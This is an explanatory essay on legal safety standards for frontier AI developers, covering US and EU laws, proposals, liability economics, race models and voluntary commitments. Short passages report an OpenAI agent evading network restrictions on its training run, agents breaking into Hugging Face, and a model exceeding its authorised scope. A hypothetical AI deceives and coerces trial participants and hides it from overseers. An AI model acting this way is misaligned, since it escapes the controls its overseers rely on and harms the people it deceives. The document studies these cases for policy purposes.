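# Safety standards for frontier AI developers: what could justify them and whether their aims can be met

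## What binding safety standards require and what a justification must show

Safety standards for frontier AI developers are legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They aim to lower the chance that a model contributes to a very large harm, like a biological attack or a cyberattack that no human is directing. The European Union and California already have such duties in force, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and federal and California legislators are considering stronger ones. Most existing US duties concern publishing and reporting. Whether governments should go further depends partly on facts (how dangerous the models are and what a rule could change) and partly on what developers owe to people who never agreed to bear the risk.

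### Which developers and which risks

In policy discussions, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition deliberately includes models that only might be this dangerous, because developers have to take many of the precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do.

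The same paper acknowledges that its definition is too loose to write into law, and legislators have since used computing power as a stand-in. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

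An advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can usually work out before training whether the law will apply to it. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues warned that better data and algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model with less computation, so California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

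Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating so few companies. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a new model without anyone predicting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent every misuse. And a model can spread quickly beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards, for example through open release. All three reasons favour acting early, on whoever trains the newest models. California's legislature added that it wished to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, while conceding that their models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk too. The narrow scope therefore rests on a judgement about where the danger will appear first, and it would be harder to justify if very capable models became cheap to train.

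Catastrophic risk generally means the chance of very large harm, such as mass death or loss of control over an AI system. The California statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Harms that build up over thousands of small incidents don't count either, however large the total, so most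 everyday complaints about AI fall outside these laws.

Three terms recur in the statutes and the debate. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. An evaluation can supply evidence for a safety case, but a good result is not enough on its own, because someone still has to argue that the test would have caught the danger.

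### Four kinds of duty

Governments can bind a developer in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who decides what is safe enough.

The weakest kind of requirement is disclosure, under which the developer must publish or report certain facts but the law sets no level of safety. In California, for example, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and a large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A developer could publish alarming results and still release the model without breaching this duty.

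A stronger duty requires the developer to comply with a framework that it writes itself. Under the amended bill text published by the New York State Senate, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The framework must cover subjects listed in the law, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it constrains a developer little if its framework promises little.

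Under a government-set standard, a public body decides what the developer must achieve or do. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed this approach in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a covered model.

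The strongest duty is to obtain approval before training or release. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. Under a licence, a developer must wait for an authority's approval, whereas under the other three duties it may proceed on its own judgement and answer afterwards for any breach. None of the three state laws goes this far. New York will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and involves no judgement about the model.

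Strictly speaking, only the last three are binding safety standards, meaning legal duties to reach a level of safety or follow a safety practice, with a penalty for failure. A justification for any of them must show that it is better than disclosure, the lighter alternative.

### The law in December 2026

California was the first state to adopt binding safety standards for frontier developers, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 requires developers to disclose information and follow their own frameworks, partly to give policymakers better evidence. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they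 use only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

The law is uneven about whether an incident must hurt someone to be reportable. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run it) counts only if death or bodily injury results.

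New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger than it is now. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it had itself determined to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act closely follows California's law, and its list of duties does not include the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now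 cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York still goes beyond California by requiring faster incident reports and establishing a dedicated office, which the large developers pay for.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, repeats most of the same duties. From 2028, it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings along with a redacted report, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

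The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates a wider category of models, general-purpose AI. Every provider must supply some documentation. Article 55 also requires providers whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the state laws because it includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The legislature imposed the duty to mitigate, which puts the EU closer than any US state to a government-set standard, but the Act does not quantify acceptable risk. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published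 in July 2025, fills in much of the detail and lets signatories define their own criteria for accepting a risk.

| Law | Who owes the fuller duties | Incident report due | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | $1 million | AGORA; BillTrack50 |
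| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above a compute threshold with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | National Law Review |
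| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Articles 51 to 55 and 101 of the Act |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to the fuller duties, one with revenue just above $500 million, and it is negligible for the market leaders.

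### What governments may add

The most detailed proposal for stronger duties came from California on 18 November 2026. A report by the state's Government Operations Agency, written with advice from four outside experts, proposed moving from developers' own frameworks to a government-set standard. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

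CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the auditors, cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

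It is unclear which companies the standards would cover. The governor's office speaks of baselines for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties on major developers of advanced models. The difference matters because the reasons for regulating frontier developers do not obviously apply to other companies. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

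The federal executive has instead backed a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. On paper, the promise of an external auditor resembles what Illinois will require from 2028, but no court can enforce the Accord.

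Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law at the start of December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

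The July text would bar states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on incident reports, outside audits and risk disclosure. On 19 November, Trahan proposed reversing this so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that she may advance it without Obernolte.

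Other proposals are less strict or stricter than this one. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. At the strictest end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

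Any of these bills will be hard to enact. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) concludes that only light-touch rules are likely to survive.

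### The argument in five premises

Supporters of binding standards give many different reasons, but most of their cases need the same steps:

1. Severe harm from frontier models is possible.
2. Developers will not prevent enough of it unless the law binds them.
3. The proposed standard would reduce it.
4. The reduction is worth its cost, or developers owe it to others regardless of cost.
5. No lighter measure would do as well.

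A government has good reason to impose the standard if all five hold, but the case for it fails, at least in this form, if any one of them does not.

The first and third premises are empirical. The first requires only that harm be possible, but a bare possibility is weak support for a standard, so the later argument depends heavily on how likely and how large the harm is. The third is harder to meet than it looks, because developers must be able to do what the standard requires, someone must be able to tell whether they did, and a public body must be able to act when they did not, all while competitors in other countries may face no such rule. A well-designed standard could still fail on any of these points.

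The second premise involves both a factual question, how much developers will spend on safety when left alone, and a value judgment about how much is enough. That judgment depends on the fourth premise. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will say that a developer has done enough when the next precaution would cost more than the harm it averts. Someone who thinks that people have a claim not to have grave risks imposed on them may require more, and may not care much what the precaution costs the developer.

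Most of the moral disagreement is about the fourth premise. Its first half still depends heavily on facts, because somebody has to estimate the harm averted and the benefits lost or delayed, but its second half is entirely a moral claim. The fifth premise is mostly an empirical comparison of the standard with its alternatives (disclosure alone, liability after the event, and voluntary commitments such as the Accord). It also involves some value judgement, since people disagree about how heavy a burden a given rule is.

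California's legislature in effect asserted the first two premises when it passed SB 53. In its findings, it recorded a "concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and stated that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently under their voluntary policies. The finding about reporting supports a duty to report. It gives much less support to a state-set baseline or a shutdown power, which would need evidence that developers' precautions are inadequate.

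Each kind of duty needs its own version of the argument. Disclosure places little burden on developers, so the fourth premise is easy to grant, but publication averts harm only if somebody reacts to what they read, so the third premise is harder to establish. Prior approval could avert more harm, provided that the approving body can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. But it delays useful models as well as dangerous ones, and it must do better than every weaker duty to satisfy the fifth premise.

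Some objections raised against safety standards are about inconsistency between standards. In the December debate that Keith reports, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that inconsistent state requirements fall especially hard on smaller businesses. That is a reason to prefer one standard to fifty, but it doesn't settle how strict that standard should be or whether it should be binding.

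Doubts about the premises also add up. A reader who is 80 percent confident in each of the five and treats them as independent should be only about 33 percent confident that all five are true. This weakens the case for a standard less than it seems to, because the premises are not really independent and because uncertainty about the first and third can be included in the weighing that the fourth requires. A standard with only a one-in-three chance of averting a disaster may still be worth having if the disaster is bad enough and the burden of the standard is small enough. Doubt about the second or fifth premise is harder to include in that weighing, because if developers would have taken the same precautions anyway, or a lighter rule would have produced them, the standard adds a burden without adding any benefit.

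## Would developers do enough without being compelled?

The usual reason to doubt that developers would do enough voluntarily is economic. A developer that takes a precaution provides all the staff and computing power and accepts the delay, while most of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who choose and profit from the activity that causes it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI.

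Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces expected harm (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) by H. The precaution is worth taking for society as a whole if C is less than H, but a developer that expects to bear only a share k of the harm gains from it only if C is less than kH. The developer would therefore lack reason to take worthwhile precautions that cost more than kH but less than H. If this argument is right, developers would take some precautions but too few, and the size of the shortfall would depend on k.

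For everyday faults, k may be quite high. A developer whose model deletes customers' files loses business, and its loss could even exceed the customers'. But k shrinks as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Its executives would suffer in a global disaster too, but each is one person among billions, so they would still weigh only a small part of the harm unless they also cared about everyone else. The externality argument is therefore strongest for the catastrophic harms that the frontier laws cover.

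Developers also do not capture all the benefits of their models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung observed in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that making developers pay for all the harm could deter activities that help outsiders more than they hurt them. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that letting developers impose risks without paying for them is a badly targeted subsidy. His reply seems right for precautions in particular, since a safeguard that removes much of the risk but little of the usefulness preserves nearly all the benefits to outsiders.

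### Negligence and the custom of an industry

Liability works by raising k. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that this duty already covers frontier developers, although in 2024 they found little if any case law on general-purpose models. If a developer released a model without testing it properly and a criminal used it to write a destructive computer worm, the developer could plausibly owe damages.

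American judges have a rough formula for reasonable care, which the federal appeals judge Learned Hand stated in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P times L, where P is the probability of the accident without the precaution and L is the resulting loss. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, and for these P should be the reduction in probability. This is the same test as asking whether C is less than H, so a court that applied it perfectly would demand exactly the precautions that are worth their cost to society.

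Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932, in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barges in a storm. Its crew missed the weather warnings because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo, so the owners should have supplied one whatever their competitors did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the decision as precedent that common practice is no defence.

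A court could therefore find every frontier developer negligent if all of them skipped a cheap and effective test. Kierans and colleagues also infer that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, already carry some legal weight, because judges consult them when deciding what was reasonable.

But the cargo owners in 1932 could point to an existing device, with a known price, that would have picked up the forecast. Someone harmed by a model that deceived its operators may be unable to name a comparable precaution, because researchers do not yet know which one would have worked. Weil concludes that negligence law will enforce only well-established precautions. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care, because this gives the developer a reason to search for safeguards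 that nobody has invented yet. American courts already apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the courts are quite hesitant to add to that list.

### When liability is the better tool

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether private parties or a public authority knows more about the risky activity, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. He was writing about accidents in general, but each factor applies fairly clearly to AI.

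Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company knows more than the authority. Developers do know more about their own models, as both Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues agree. But if ten companies have equally dangerous models and each makes its own estimate of the danger, the company with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to go ahead, and its estimate is probably too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues an item wins the auction. A common rule would also bind the least worried company.

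The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is a reason to regulate, though a stronger one for small harms than for large ones. A victim of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. Several companies may have contributed to the system, and some courts may excuse the developer because a criminal misused it, as courts in some states have excused gun manufacturers. After a catastrophe, investigators would presumably look much harder for the cause. Even then, van der Merwe and colleagues note, judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair or socially undesirable.

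Administrative cost seems less important here. Courts cost little while nothing goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs a budget every year. But a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, and a lawsuit about whether a training procedure was reasonable would be long and technical. Several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and the final judgment, while the field changes every few months.

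What matters most is whether a developer could pay for the harm it causes. If a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 0.10 percent to 0.05 percent, expected harm falls by $5 billion, and society comes out $4 billion ahead after paying for the precaution. But if the company can lose at most $1 trillion, counting everything it owns and all its insurance, its own expected loss falls by only $0.5 billion (0.05 percent of $1 trillion). The precaution would leave the company $0.5 billion worse off, so it declines.

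By Hand's formula, skipping the precaution is plainly negligent, since $1 billion is less than $5 billion, and a court could rule so after the disaster. But the company could pay only a tenth of the damages. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Because it cannot pay for the harm it causes, the prospect of owing the money does not deter it. In this example k is 0.1, and the company would take the precaution only if k exceeded 0.2. It would therefore need more than $2 trillion to lose, or more than $4 trillion if it saw an even chance of escaping liability altogether.

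The numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. If the possible harm were $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the expected harm averted would double, but the company's own saving would stay at $0.5 billion. As Weil writes in Noema, once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm might be. This matters a great deal for AI if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

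These arguments do not make regulation better than liability in every case. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither one alone produces the right level of care, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies discount damages they might never have to pay. In his model, using both is generally best.

### Charging for near misses

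Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe. He proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a much larger one. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so the developer would also pay for the $2 billion in expected harm.

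The award is the right size only if a system this dangerous, when it doesn't cause a catastrophe, nearly always causes a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. If that happened only one time in ten, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to correct for this, and if near misses were rarer still, it would soon be large enough to bankrupt the company, which brings back the original problem.

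Weil acknowledges legal obstacles too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation (200 times, in his example). A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem, but it does not make the jury's estimate more accurate.

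Some dangers may come without warning. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his liability scheme fails if the systems that could cause a catastrophe are unlikely to cause a smaller, similar harm first. It also fails if the cheapest way to avoid near misses does little to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a developer might train a model to behave well on small tasks without changing what it would do given a larger opportunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that fear of a lawsuit can also discourage companies from investigating risks at all, since a written record of a danger may later help to prove negligence.

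Compulsory insurance addresses some of these problems. Weil would require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only after an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. The developer would pay for the risk in advance through its premiums, and a more cautious party would have to agree to the deployment. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already requires American nuclear plant operators to carry insurance. It also caps their liability, which Weil would not do for AI developers because he wants them or their insurers to bear the worst risks.

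It is doubtful that anyone would sell such a policy. Insurers usually cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they may be unable to cover such uncertain and potentially large risks. If no insurer offered coverage, the requirement would amount to a ban for any company that couldn't raise the capital itself. If insurers did offer it, they would decide which models are safe enough to deploy, much as a licensing authority does. Weil himself calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. The version of liability that comes closest to solving the judgment-proof problem is therefore hardly lighter than a safety standard.

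*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes rewarding developers with relief from liability. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify that they met a heightened standard of care, and would in return be protected from tort claims over misuse by their customers. Developers would find this attractive only if they already feared such claims. The protection would also weaken their incentive to do more than the certifier asks, an effect that van der Merwe and colleagues expect from conditional liability shields generally.

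### Competition

The argument so far applies to a single developer, but rivals can make each other less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at the University of Oxford, modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

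How much safety a team sacrifices depends on how much it minds losing. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader's safety level (its chance of avoiding disaster) is s, the follower must cut its own to just below s − d to overtake. The follower gains by doing so if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to it of letting the leader win. This is true whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

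With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader in the model chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. More generally, additional teams can increase the danger in the model. Better information about who is ahead can also increase it, because a team that knows how close its rivals are has more reason to lower its safety to exactly the level that wins.

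The model has no regulator, but it can be extended with a law that forbids both teams to go below 0.7 on safety. With the same lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader can now choose full safety, because the follower would have to drop below 0.7 to overtake it. The minimum raises the follower's standard and also lets the leader use its lead to be more cautious. The benefit disappears if the follower is outside the law's reach, as a foreign rival might be.

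In this deliberately simple model, the race has one winner and ends for good, and no customer ever pays for safety. In the actual market, companies compete month after month, and one that causes an accident can lose customers to the others. Still, liability does little about the part of the problem that the model describes. In Weil's example, a company publishes an AI model, its rivals learn from it, and a third company hurries as a result and causes harm. No court would plausibly hold the first company responsible.

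### What companies promised and what they did

Voluntary commitments are the other lighter measure. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too recent to judge, but earlier commitments have been assessed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as adversarial testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

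The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this area as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none received full marks.) Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This pattern is expected under the externality argument, because advertising a model's abilities brings in customers, while guarding its weights mostly protects other people.

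But a score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have done the work. Most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The study also can't show whether a company that met an indicator did so because of its promise. The leading developers scored considerably higher than the rest, with the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaging 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies, several of which hardly train frontier models.

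More demanding commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that did exist. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control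 was 6 percent.

| Company | White House commitments met (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The framework scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and they graded the promises in each document rather than the company's conduct. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, which may be a more telling figure. For most companies, then, much of the shortfall consists of promises that at least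 one competitor has been willing to make. Some of those promises may have been easy to make, however. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may never have to act on what it wrote.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped the commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in much of the document. Google DeepMind's third version allowed the company to justify a deployment by how little risk it added relative to competitors. Meta and Anthropic had comparable clauses. These clauses are understandable because a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone much safer. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one company lowering its standard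 gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

The clearest example of a commitment giving way to competition is Anthropic's pledge to pause training, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Other developers adopted similar provisions, and by December 2025 eight of the twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR.

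On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where a team is only as cautious as its lead allows.

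Opinions differ on how serious a breach this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to say so openly than to break them silently. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done.

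The defence is a fair account of what Anthropic had promised, but by that account the promise depended on competitors. A commitment that a developer can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep offers little protection in the situation people wanted it for. The episode shows that a developer with an unusually strong public commitment to safety thought it would lose too much by being bound alone. It does not show that Anthropic became less careful in practice, and version 3.0 added new reporting.

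### The restraint of 2026

Developers have also held back when doing so set back their own work. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions on its training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

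OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Developers have sometimes reported unwelcome results before any accident forced them to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings under their frameworks, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold.

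This is evidence against a crude reading of the externality argument. Idle computing power is expensive, and a company that cared only about winning would not have stopped for weeks while its competitors carried on. In the race model, stopping suggests either that the company had a comfortable lead or that there was less enmity between competitors than the pessimistic examples assume.

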